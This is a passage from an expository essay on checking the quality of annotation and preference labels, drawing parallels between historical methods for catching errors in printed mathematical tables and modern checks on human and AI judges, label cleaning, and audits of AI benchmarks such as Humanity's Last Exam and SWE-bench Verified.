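In dependent verification, a reviewer sees the first annotator's label and accepts or changes it. In independent verification, the reviewer labels the item without seeing the first label, and someone then compares the two. An annotator who confirms a label suggested by software is also doing dependent verification.

Dependent verification is faster, but reviewers may accept labels that they would not have chosen themselves. Suppose 500 of 10,000 two-way labels are wrong. A reviewer who sees the labels and misses half of the wrong ones will correct 250, and a manager who bases the error rate on corrections will report 2.5 per cent instead of 5. If the two people's errors are unrelated, an independent reviewer who also errs 5 per cent of the time will disagree with 475 of the wrong labels and miss only 25. But this reviewer will also disagree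 with 475 correct labels, so someone has to settle 950 disputes.

A manager can measure how much seeing the label influences reviewers by hiding it on a random tenth of the items. In this example, the hidden labels would contain about 48 detectable errors per thousand, but reviewers who saw the label would correct only 25 per thousand.

The best argument for showing the earlier work comes from an experiment on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues describe it in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*. In 2018, volunteers transcribed handwritten letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. Volunteers in one group transcribed each line alone, and software combined their versions. Those in the other group could open earlier transcriptions of a line and accept one, edit one or start afresh.

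An expert transcribed 19 pages for comparison. The researchers counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each group's text into the expert's. The group that could see earlier work was closer to the expert on 14 pages, the other group was closer on four, and they tied on one (one-sided p = 0.021). The group that could see earlier work also completed about 31 per cent more lines.

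This result challenges the case for independence, though the experiment was small and the groups were not quite comparable. Visitors who had not logged in all went to the group that worked alone. The largest gaps were on three pages with technical or layout problems. On two, the software had merged lines of small print, and on the third the system had failed to link the page for the group that worked alone. But removing those pages strengthened the result (p = 0.004). The 19 pages also came from only five letters, and pages in the same handwriting tend to be similarly hard or easy. If the correlation between pages of a letter were 0.3, the 19 pages would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

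The volunteers' agreement also meant less when they could see earlier work. They submitted unchanged about 80 per cent of the earlier transcriptions they opened. The project treated a line as complete when its consensus score, roughly the average number of people who agreed on each word, reached three. One person's reading and two people's acceptances could therefore complete a line, which is weaker evidence than three separate readings. Even though it left them with this weaker evidence, Blickhan and colleagues' decision to close the version for people working alone after seeing the results was reasonable, since the version that showed earlier work gave them better text in less time.

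The earlier work probably helped because volunteers could check it against the page. On one difficult letter, many of those who worked alone did not attempt the most cramped lines. A previous reading gives the next person a starting point, and a wrong word may be obvious when they compare it with the ink. A preference label helps much less, because a reviewer who learns only that the first annotator chose B has nothing to check. With a note that B recommends a stronger fuse, the reviewer knows where to look.

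It therefore makes sense to show the second annotator the first annotator's evidence but not the verdict. The second annotator could choose an answer first, then see the passages the first annotator marked, and change the answer if those passages reveal something new. If the software keeps both choices, the manager has an independent label as well as a better-informed one. With χ Cephei, by contrast, Stratford was examining figures on which two people had already agreed, and he let them pass.

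### Making the second judgment different

A different method usually costs more than another annotator, but it can be worth the price. Three annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and so are two judgments whose errors have a correlation of 0.05. A manager with the money for three ordinary labels could therefore buy one, spend the price of the other two on a second judgment made by a different method, and get about the same benefit.

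Some changes take almost no effort, such as shuffling the order in which answers appear. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators choose whichever answer comes first, and 65 per cent of the others choose the safe answer, A, over B. If the software always shows B first, A will get only 45.5 per cent of the labels, and collecting more will make the wrong result look more certain. If it shuffles the order for each annotator, A will get 60.5 per cent, because the careless choices will be split evenly between the two answers.

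A separate question about safety helps most when one person compares the answers and another judges whether they are safe. A friendly tone is more likely to sway someone deciding which answer is better than someone deciding whether the advice might cause a fire, so the two people are less likely to make the same mistake.

For the most important items, the second person can work without seeing either answer. An electrician who reads only the user's question might calculate that a 2,300-watt kettle draws 10 amps. An ordinary 13-amp fuse should carry that current, so the electrician might conclude that there is a fault if the fuse keeps blowing. Someone else can then compare answers A and B with this advice. As with Sang's two routes to a logarithm, the electrician reaches the result without relying on the text that may have misled the first annotator.

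A company can also have two groups of annotators label the same sample of items, one using an approved AI assistant and the other working without AI, perhaps in a supervised office. When the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups choose different answers, a specialist reads the item. The specialist should not use the same assistant, and should not see which group chose which answer until after making a choice.

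## Checking a batch for internal consistency

Calculating a table twice doubles its cost, so table makers also used checks that did not repeat the work. The entries in a table follow a known law, so a wrong entry rarely fits its neighbours, and someone who can only subtract can find it by taking differences between entries. Preference labels follow no such law, but a few regularities can partly take its place.

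### Differencing a table of cubes

Differencing means subtracting each entry in a table from the next one, then treating the results the same way, and so on. Gruenberger (1952), in *Computing Manual*, a training book for punched-card operators, demonstrates it on the cubes of whole numbers, whose third differences are always 6. Suppose a computer tabulates the cubes of 1 to 10 and writes 334 instead of 343 for the cube of 7. Each difference below stands on the row of the later number in the subtraction:

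| Number | Cube as written | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Departure from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 334 | 118 | 27 | −3 | −9 |
| 8 | 512 | 178 | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | 39 | −21 | −27 |
| 10 | 1000 | 271 | 54 | 15 | 9 |

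Each third difference depends on four neighbouring entries, so one wrong entry changes four third differences. It shifts them by the error times 1, −3, 3 and −1, and the departures here are −9 times those multipliers. The pattern starts on row 7, so the cube of 7 is the wrong entry. The first departure equals the error, so the entry is 9 too low and should be 343. Finding this took 24 subtractions and no multiplication.

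The size of the error is also a clue to its cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so an error of 9 probably came from a swap.

A mistake that carries forward leaves a different pattern. If the computer had built the table by addition and slipped at 7, every later entry would also have been 9 too low. The third differences would have differed from 6 by −9, 18 and −9, which is −9 times 1, −2 and 1. A checker can therefore tell from the pattern whether to correct one entry or all the entries from the mistake onward.

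### Errors that differencing misses

Most tables contain rounded numbers, and rounding disturbs the differences too. *Checking by Differences—I* (Miller, 1950) gives the example of a five-place table with two digits swapped in the logarithm of 19, giving 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. In the correct table, all the fifth differences are single digits, in units of the last place. In the faulty one, three of them are −180, 182 and −89. A single error should appear in these three differences multiplied by 10, 10 and 5, with alternating signs. Miller added their absolute values, divided by 25 and got 18.04, so the entry had to be 18 units too low.

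Rounding can hide smaller errors. Each correctly rounded entry may be off by half a unit, and in the eighth differences these half-units can in theory add up to 128 units. An error of one unit in one entry adds at most 70. By Miller's calculation, eighth differences are certain to expose an isolated error only if it is at least 3.2 units. In practice Comrie used a stricter limit and rechecked any eighth difference above 80, or about one in a hundred. Table makers could avoid most of this problem by carrying extra digits until they had finished differencing. Any error large enough to affect the printed figure then stood out.

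Extra digits do not help with an error that varies smoothly. If someone adds 5 to every cube, the third differences are still 6. A wrong constant has much the same effect. Suppose a computer multiplies the cubes by π but uses 3.1461 instead of 3.1416. The third differences will all be 18.877 rather than 18.850. A checker who only looks for irregularities will pass the whole table, because every entry is wrong in the same way.

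### The 1941 logarithm tables

The Mathematical Tables Project used several checks together on its four volumes of natural logarithms, written ln, which have the base 2.718… instead of 10. The first two volumes cover the whole numbers up to 99,999, and the other two cover decimals from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.0001, all to 16 places. According to Roegel, the staff started from logarithms that the Dutch artillery officer Isaac Wolfram had calculated in the eighteenth century. They found the logarithms of most other numbers by adding those of their factors. For a prime number n above 10,009 they used the even numbers on either side:

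ln n = (ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)) / 2 + 1 / (2n² − 1)

With this method, a mistake in an early logarithm could affect many later ones. An error in ln 7, for example, would affect the logarithm of every multiple of 7. Differencing suits such a table well because the wrong entries would be seven rows apart, each inconsistent with the correct entries around it.

The staff calculated the logarithms to 20 places and differenced them. They then rounded to 16 places and differenced the table again, which could catch slips made in rounding or copying. The four extra digits made small errors nearly harmless. An error of three units in the 20th place might escape the first differencing, but it would change the 16th digit in only about 3 entries in 10,000.

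The last two volumes allowed another check. Since 0.2805 is 2805 divided by 10,000, its logarithm is ln 2805 − 4 ln 10, and the staff derived all the decimals' logarithms by this subtraction. They then added the entries in groups of ten. Each sum had to differ from the matching sum in the first two volumes by 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034, so one comparison tested ten subtractions. It could not test the original logarithms, because an error in ln 2805 would pass unchanged into ln 0.2805. Swapping two entries within a group would also leave the sum unchanged, though differencing would detect the swap.

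A wrong constant could have passed all these tests. The comparison with Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica* was the best protection against that, and it revealed no error in either table. Thompson's logarithms had the base 10, so the staff multiplied sums of ten of his logarithms by ln 10 before comparing them with their own. Above 10,000, they skipped only the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000, whose logarithms Thompson had not yet published. The staff did find errors in Wolfram's table, which they had used as starting material. The introduction to the 1941 volumes lists 13 faulty logarithms in it, most or all of them misprints.

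Copying a finished table could still introduce errors. In IBM's *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950), Milton Abramowitz, who had worked on the 1941 tables, reports that a card-controlled typewriter made one error in 35,000 ten-digit numbers. At that rate, a table of 100,000 entries would contain about three errors. Abramowitz wanted a machine that could read the typed pages back to check them, since the earlier tests showed only that the cards were right.

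### Reversing the order of two answers

To check labels in this way, a manager needs a rule that should hold for every item. The safest rule is that the order in which two answers appear should not affect which is better. We know this before anyone collects a label, just as we know from algebra what the third differences of the cubes must be.

If the software shuffles the order of the two answers in each pair, annotators should choose the first one about half the time. In 1,000 labels, a count of first-answer choices below about 470 or above 530 would be unlikely by chance. If three annotators in ten always choose the first answer, the count will be about 650. Like checking the sum of ten values, this tests many items at once but does not show which are wrong. To find those, someone has to judge the pairs again in the opposite order, which doubles the work.

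Having an AI judge compare two answers again in reverse order takes little effort, and the verdict often changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test of three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. The two verdicts were inconsistent on 25.3 per cent of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2 per cent for Llama3-8B.

High rates like the last one cannot come from random error alone. Suppose a judge has a steady preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p each time. The two verdicts will name different winners with probability:

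2p(1 − p)

This never exceeds 50 per cent. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability q will name different winners with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

This rate is never below 50 per cent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this reasoning to a panel of AI judges whose verdicts changed on 55.4 per cent of pairs overall. Gemma's rate was 78.8 per cent, the same as a judge would produce by picking the first position 88 per cent of the time. Llama and Qwen were below 50 per cent, so their reversals could have had either cause.

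The direction of the changes also helps show whether the errors are random, since random error would favor the first and second positions about equally. In a test on summaries reported in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, choosing the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

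Stronger models have less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that the first position's share of wins was 0.2 percentage points from an even split for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all be within 5 points, but only one was. Even so, an even split is weak evidence of quality, since a judge who tossed a coin would favour neither position but would still reverse its verdicts half the time.

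Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a bias towards one position. It doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because an answer's length is the same in both orders. Other details of the layout can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines AI judges that score answers against a rubric. Even the least biased judge changed its top answer in 21 to 38 per cent of cases when a balanced set of orders replaced a fixed one.

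### Repeating items

David Grant, in a section on questionnaires for Gruenberger's manual, wrote that the order of options affects people too. He also warned that people who fill in the same questionnaire again a week or two later give quite different answers. Surprisingly, answers to supposedly factual questions changed more than answers about attitudes, which suggests that carelessness caused much of the problem.

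A manager can measure an annotator's consistency by putting some earlier items back into their work. The ten ChatGPT users who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. If each user had steady preferences and made mistakes independently in the two rounds, they made mistakes on 20 per cent of comparisons. The true rate was probably lower, because people can change their minds about answers of nearly equal quality.

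A small number of repeats is not enough to judge an individual annotator. If an annotator changes 10 of 50 repeated labels, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. Repeats also don't reveal consistent mistakes. An annotator who always overlooks the advice about the fuse will choose the same dangerous answer both times.

### Cycles in preferences

When an annotator compares several answers to the same prompt, the choices should usually fit into a ranking. If the annotator prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. Finding cycles requires no new annotation when the comparisons already exist.

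The check misses most slips, however. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each click goes wrong with probability e. The chance of a cycle is:

e(1 − e)

When an annotator compares three answers in pairs and one click in ten is wrong, 27 per cent of the triples contain at least one wrong label, but only 9 per cent contain a cycle. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the annotator reverses only A and B, the choices still fit the ranking B, A, C. A single wrong label creates a cycle only if it reverses the best and worst answers.

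A cycle among three answers also does not show which label is wrong, but more comparisons can help. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the annotator mistakenly prefers D to A, there are two such cycles, one through B and one through C. The only label in both is the choice between A and D, so that is the one to check first. Similarly, four disturbed third differences all point to the same cube.

AI judges produce cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had two older models compare answers from sets of three other models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4 to 8 per cent of prompts, most often when the three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give. Bias towards answers shown in one position explained some of the cycles but not all.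 When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders, they found no cycles among the models, so the inconsistencies had largely cancelled out.

The difficulty with using cycles as an error check is that some of them are genuine. Imagine a careful annotator who chooses whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities:

| | Safety | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
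| Answer A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Answer B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Answer C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on safety and tone, B beats C on safety and brevity, and C beats A on tone and brevity. The annotator has followed the rule every time, yet the preferences form a cycle.

Majority votes can also form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. If three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), feedback from varied groups often contains such cycles.

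A standard reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, because it gives each answer a single score and scores always form a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match a set of preferences only if they contain no cycles. Some researchers use a different kind of model, such as the one in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which scores pairs of answers instead of single ones. Others change the data, using methods such as the one in *ELSPR* (2025), which automatically filters cyclic preferences out of the training data for AI judges.

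The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is more selective. It corrects or gives less weight to labels in a cycle when they contradict a reward model that the team tested against human-verified data. The pipeline's labels reached 93 per cent agreement on objective items and 84 per cent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 per cent for human annotation alone and 75 and 63 per cent for AI annotation alone. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it does not show how much the check for cycles contributed.

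### Labels that surprise a trained model

A team can also train a model to predict what labels normally look like, then search for exceptions. It can divide the data into five parts, train on four, and predict the labels in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a model that was not trained on that item's label.

Confident learning uses such predictions to list labels that may be wrong. Suppose a team is sorting scanned pages, and the model gives pages labelled "memo" an average probability of 0.80 of being memos, which becomes the threshold. If the model gives a page labelled "letter" a 0.85 probability of being a memo, that label is suspect. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt and colleagues used the method to find obvious errors in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits that most researchers had assumed to be error-free. Their follow-up,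 *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), explains how noisy predictions can cause the method to make mistakes. In that study, people checked the suspected errors.

Larson and Leach (2026) tested confident learning on a much larger scale in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They reviewed all 400,000 labels in a widely used collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. In the test portion of 40,000 pages, they found 4,719 labels that were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning with 11 models to see how many of these labels it would find.

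Depending on the model, between 40 and 57 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with about 12 per cent for pages picked at random. But the flags covered only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of all the wrong labels, and the most accurate model found the fewest. It flagged about 880 pages, and about 500 of them had wrong labels. Automatically deleting every label it flagged would have removed about 380 correct labels and left about 4,200 wrong ones in place.

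Confident learning did poorly where errors were common. Among pages labelled "letter", 30.7 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the method found 12.3 per cent of those errors. Among pages labelled "specification", only 3.4 per cent were wrong, and it found 36.0 per cent. Most of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" in the full collection were memos. The models had trained on thousands of memos with that label, so they probably did not give it a low probability on another memo.

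### Influence on a trusted set

Influence functions bring in some outside evidence. They estimate how a model's error on a small set of trusted labels would change if one training label counted slightly more, without retraining the model:

influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_label

g_trusted measures how the error on the trusted set changes as the model's parameters change, and g_label measures the same for the error on the label in question. H describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the trained model. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

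Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed a simpler method that needs no trusted labels for deciding what a human expert should inspect first. They tested it by reversing 10 per cent of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or normal mail. Inspecting the most influential emails first repaired the data with fewer checks than inspecting them in random order or starting with those the model fitted worst.

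Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to preference labels that Anthropic had collected. Their trusted set contained comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, so the method would pick out labels that rewarded length. People then examined the 100 most suspect labels and 100 random ones:

| | Wrong | Correct | No better answer |
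|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect labels | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random labels | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A reviewer who reads the suspect labels first will find more than three times as many errors per hour. Still, more than half of the suspect labels were correct or had no right answer.

The trusted set can be small. In a test with artificially reversed labels, 50 trusted comparisons were enough for good results. But the trusted set has to resemble the data. With the original trusted set, the method ranked a reversed label as more suspect than a normal one about 80 per cent of the time. With trusted labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset, this fell to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

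Choosing the trusted set also means choosing what counts as an error. A set of concise answers exposes labels that reward length, but it may also flag correct labels for questions that need a long answer. To find unsafe labels, a manager would have to build a different set, probably with help from specialists such as electricians.

### When the pattern comes from the labels

The third differences of the cubes of consecutive integers should always be 6, regardless of any mistakes a human computer makes in the table. Confident learning lacks an independent standard like this because the model learns what a normal label looks like from the same labels it is checking, so it also learns any mistake that most annotators make.

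In the kettle example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 labels on similar pairs favour a friendly but dangerous answer, and 100 favour the safe one. A model trained on these labels will assign a low probability to the 100 correct ones. If the company deletes them, the data will look cleaner, but every remaining label will favour the dangerous answer. A reward model that fitted the original labels exactly would score the dangerous answer 2.2 points above the safe one. The remaining labels set no upper limit on this gap, so a reward model trained on them will favour the dangerous answer by a wider margin.

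The deleted labels may also come from people who legitimately want something different. It is unclear how often automatic cleaning removes such labels, but filters can change whose judgment counts. This happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings.

A manager can reduce the problem by training the checking model on different people's labels. A model trained on specialists' labels will assign a low probability to a preference for the stronger fuse, even when most of the other annotators prefer it. It will still miss mistakes that the specialists share.

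### What to do with flagged labels

The best argument for automatic cleaning is that it sometimes improves the trained model, and nobody can read every suspect label in a very large dataset. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. One of the best used six public reward models and treated a label as wrong when most of them disagreed with it. The table gives the average score that a reward model assigned to the answers of a language model trained on each version of the data:

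| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the labels raised the score every time, while reversing them lowered it on three of the four datasets. But small changes to the method had large effects. When the team removed only the labels that all six models rejected, the score fell on three datasets. And because a reward model did the scoring, part of any gain may come from reward models giving higher scores to the results of data chosen by other reward models.

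These results justify testing automatic removal on training data, but not using it by default. Having people review the flagged labels, and keeping the originals, is safer. If there are too many flagged labels to review, checking a sample will show whether the flags are accurate.

The sample should include labels that the check did not flag, and reviewers should not know which labels were flagged. Suppose a check flags 3,000 of 100,000 labels, and reviewers read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones. They find 120 errors among the flagged labels and 15 among the unflagged. That suggests about 1,200 errors in all the flagged labels and 4,850 in all the unflagged ones, so the check has found only about a fifth of the errors. If most of the 15 unflagged errors favour a friendly answer over a safe one, the manager has found a shared mistake that the check could not detect, and should correct the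 guideline before collecting more labels.

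## Settling disagreements and correcting published data

Comparing and differencing show where a table is probably wrong, but not always what the right figure is. An office still had to settle each discrepancy and then get the correct figure into the printed book. People who manage feedback pipelines have the same two jobs, and if a model has already trained on the faulty data, they also have to deal with the effects on the model.

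### Redoing the work and pasting over it

The evidence suggests that when Prony's two sets of sheets disagreed, someone redid the faulty calculation. Roegel notes that this is better than copying the sheet that looks right. A copyist would carry over any other mistake on that sheet, while a new calculation gives the office another chance to find it.

The staff corrected errors by scratching out the wrong figures or gluing strips of paper over them. Some strips cover a few digits and others a whole column or page. In some places, a strip covers the end of a run with figures calculated backwards from the next pivot. In one case, someone replaced the last 20 lines of a run of logarithms of tangents this way. The engineer Lefort seems to have thought such corrections arbitrary. Roegel suspects that the office made them when a run ended too far from the next pivot, but he could not establish a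 cut-off.

He is sure the purpose was accuracy and not concealment, but the method could still hide a mistake. If a computer made an error on line 60 of a 200-line run, replacing the last 20 lines would remove the mismatch at the pivot and leave about 120 wrong entries in the middle. Glue covered the old entries, but when someone corrects a label, software can at least keep the old label along with the new one, who changed it and why.

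### Errors made in copying and printing

Lardner lists three steps that could introduce errors into published tables even when the calculations were correct: copying the results for the printer, setting the type, and printing, when digits could come loose. He guessed that some copies of Vlacq's 1628 tables were right where others were wrong because the printer had made them before an 8 and a 4 changed places.

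The share of errors that came from printing varied between tables. Misprints account for most or all of the 13 faulty logarithms in Wolfram's table. According to Roegel, the Mathematical Tables Project used a 1794 reprint of a 1778 edition, so typesetters had handled the figures at least twice. In Taylor's tables, 18 of the 19 known errors came from arithmetic. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms*, Sang compared 10,000 of Vlacq's logarithms with his own and found 42 errors. Forty were in the last place, because Vlacq had carried too few digits, and two were misprints. Sang could recognise the misprints because the differences printed next to them were correct.

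Georg Vega's 1794 revision of Vlacq's table came with a long list of corrections but repeated 41 of the 42 errors. Six of these were in the logarithms of numbers ending in zero, which Vega could have checked without calculating anything. For example, the logarithms of 2028 and 20280 have the same decimals, and Vlacq's table gave them correctly for 2028.

Prony planned a correction bureau of eight people, who would check four proofs of each page over two days and start again if their corrections differed. If the corrections matched, the printer would correct the page and supply four new proofs for a simpler check. It is unknown how far the office carried out this plan. The correctors it hired in 1795 apparently began by calculating a shorter set of tables instead.

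The rule would have been slow. Suppose a page has three misprints, and each of the four checks catches each misprint 90 per cent of the time. All four proofs will carry the same corrections only 28 per cent of the time, so a page would need about three and a half two-day cycles on average. Looking up only the corrections that differed would have been much quicker and would have missed very little, because all four checks would overlook the same misprint only once in 10,000 times.

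Software that exports, converts and merges labels can introduce errors, as typesetters did in printed tables. If a program shuffles the order of the two answers for each annotator and a faulty export fails to undo the shuffling, about half of the labels will favour the wrong answer, however careful the annotators were. A manager can look for such faults by drawing 200 labels from the final training file and comparing them with what the annotators saw and clicked. Even if a fault affects only 1 per cent of labels, this sample has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one affected label.

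### Published errata

Table makers published lists of known errors, called errata, so that owners could correct their copies by hand. Lardner picked 40 tables at random from one private collection and counted more than 3,700 errors in their errata, or over 90 per table. This count covers only errors that someone had found and admitted. A long list could mean that a table was bad, or that people had checked it thoroughly.

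Errata could be wrong too. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed the errors in Taylor's logarithms, but gave one angle as 4° 18′ 3″ instead of 14° 18′ 3″. The next year's Almanac changed it to 14° 18′ 2″, which was also wrong, and Lardner pointed out that the Almanac needed an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata".

Errata usually give the old value as well as the new one, which limited the damage here. This one told the reader to replace 3398 with 3298, and a reader who turned to the wrong line would not have found 3398 there. Label corrections can have the same safeguard if each one states the item, the old label and the new label, and the software rejects any correction whose old label does not match the one on record.

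A known error can also help locate others. In Taylor's table, a single forgotten carry in the sine of 25° 5′ 4″ made the next five sines wrong. When a manager finds a wrong label, it makes sense to check other items the same person judged that day and items that depend on the same guideline rule.

From 1943, table users had a permanent place to report errors, the quarterly journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*. Its opening article, *Introductory* (1943), states that the journal was to be a "clearing-house" for information about tables. The journal numbered its errata entries so that readers could refer to them. The contents pages of the National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943) show that the numbering had reached 69 by October 1945. At least ten of these entries concern the Mathematical Tables Project, so its tables did contain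 errors, but the contents pages do not show how many errors each entry covers. The journal's errata list of April 1943, *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943), was itself corrected in 1943, 1946 and 1948. *Table Errata* (1975) shows that the journal, by then renamed, was still printing such lists.

A modern counterpart is the bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, offered a reward for the first report of each serious error in a trial version. Errata and bounties both depend on users happening to notice a fault, so neither can replace a systematic check.

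### Ways to settle a disputed label

When two annotators disagree, a manager can ask a third annotator, ask a specialist, have the two discuss the item, return to the guideline, or record the disagreement without settling it.

A third vote is simple but weaker than it looks. On a two-way question, the first two votes cancel out, so the third annotator decides alone. If annotators err independently on 25 per cent of items, two of them will disagree on 3,750 of 10,000. The table shows what happens when different people settle those disputes:

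| Who settles the disputes | Disputes settled wrongly | Wrong labels in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Third annotator, right 75% of the time | 938 | 1,563 |
| Specialist, right 95% of the time | 188 | 813 |
| Specialist who is always right | 0 | 625 |

Even a perfect specialist leaves 625 wrong labels, because the two annotators made the same mistake on those items and nobody referred them to the specialist. The third annotator will probably do worse than in the table, since disputed items tend to be harder than average.

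Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used specialists to repair Humanity's Last Exam. For each question that seemed flawed but fixable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections to the question, worked solution and answer. Other experts then chose one proposal or combined them. They could compare two sets of reasoning, which is much more useful than two votes. The process repaired 1,143 of the exam's 2,500 questions, but another 689 remained uncertain. Zhai and colleagues did not compare this process with a cheaper one, so it is unclear how much the second team added.

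Discussion should work well when one annotator has noticed something that the other missed. Pointing to the advice about the stronger fuse will probably change a colleague's mind. On a question of taste, the more confident person may simply win. There is little direct evidence on this. In the Zooniverse experiment, volunteers who could see earlier transcriptions produced better text, but they did not debate the text, and they could check each word against the page. Keeping both original labels at least lets a manager see how often discussion changes the result and whose view usually prevails.

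Returning to the guideline is best when many disputes have the same cause. Suppose 120 disputes turn on whether "replace the fuse" counts as an electrical repair, and half of the annotators think it does. The two annotators labelling an item will share a reading, and therefore agree, about half the time, so the rule probably affects about 240 items in total. On about 60 of these, both annotators will have used the reading that the manager did not intend. Rewriting the rule and settling only the 120 disputes would leave those 60 labels wrong, so the manager has to find every item that the rule affects. There is indirect but fairly good evidence that clearer instructions help. Agreement rose in the *Safe RLHF* experiment when crowdworkers answered separate questions about helpfulness and safety.

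Some disagreements are worth recording as they are. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a recheck of photograph labels that kept the full distribution of judgments for each object. For one vehicle, the result was 0.69 for van, 0.08 for truck and 0.22 for "can't solve". A single label of "van" would have hidden how many people could not tell. Zhai and colleagues similarly published their 689 uncertain questions with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Recording the split suits items with too little information, as it does questions of taste. It is not enough when one annotator in three reports that an answer could start a fire, because that is a factual claim that someone should check.

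### Audits of AI test sets

Recent audits have found many errors in test sets that experts had written or reviewed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29 per cent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The test's organisers later checked for themselves and put the figure at 18 per cent. The original review was the weak step, because the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

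Choosing hard questions makes such errors more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong reference answers, and a model correctly answers 90 per cent of the other 950. If the organisers keep only the questions that the model appears to fail, they keep 95 good questions and practically all of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

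Zhai and colleagues confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. Of the other 73 per cent, some had a wrong problem or answer, some needed only clearer wording, and some the experts could not decide about. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. These gains suggest that the repairs were mostly right, but they are not independent proof, because AI models had helped to find the errors and propose repairs. Any mistakes that models share could therefore have entered the new answers.

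Coding tests have had similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a bug in real software, and hidden tests check the result. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

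This rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 16 per cent of the set would be faulty. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned. Three reviewers may have missed such problems because they could see the reference solution, which makes its details look like the natural choice. The later reviewers also had a reason to suspect the tests, because a strong model had repeatedly failed the problems they were reviewing.

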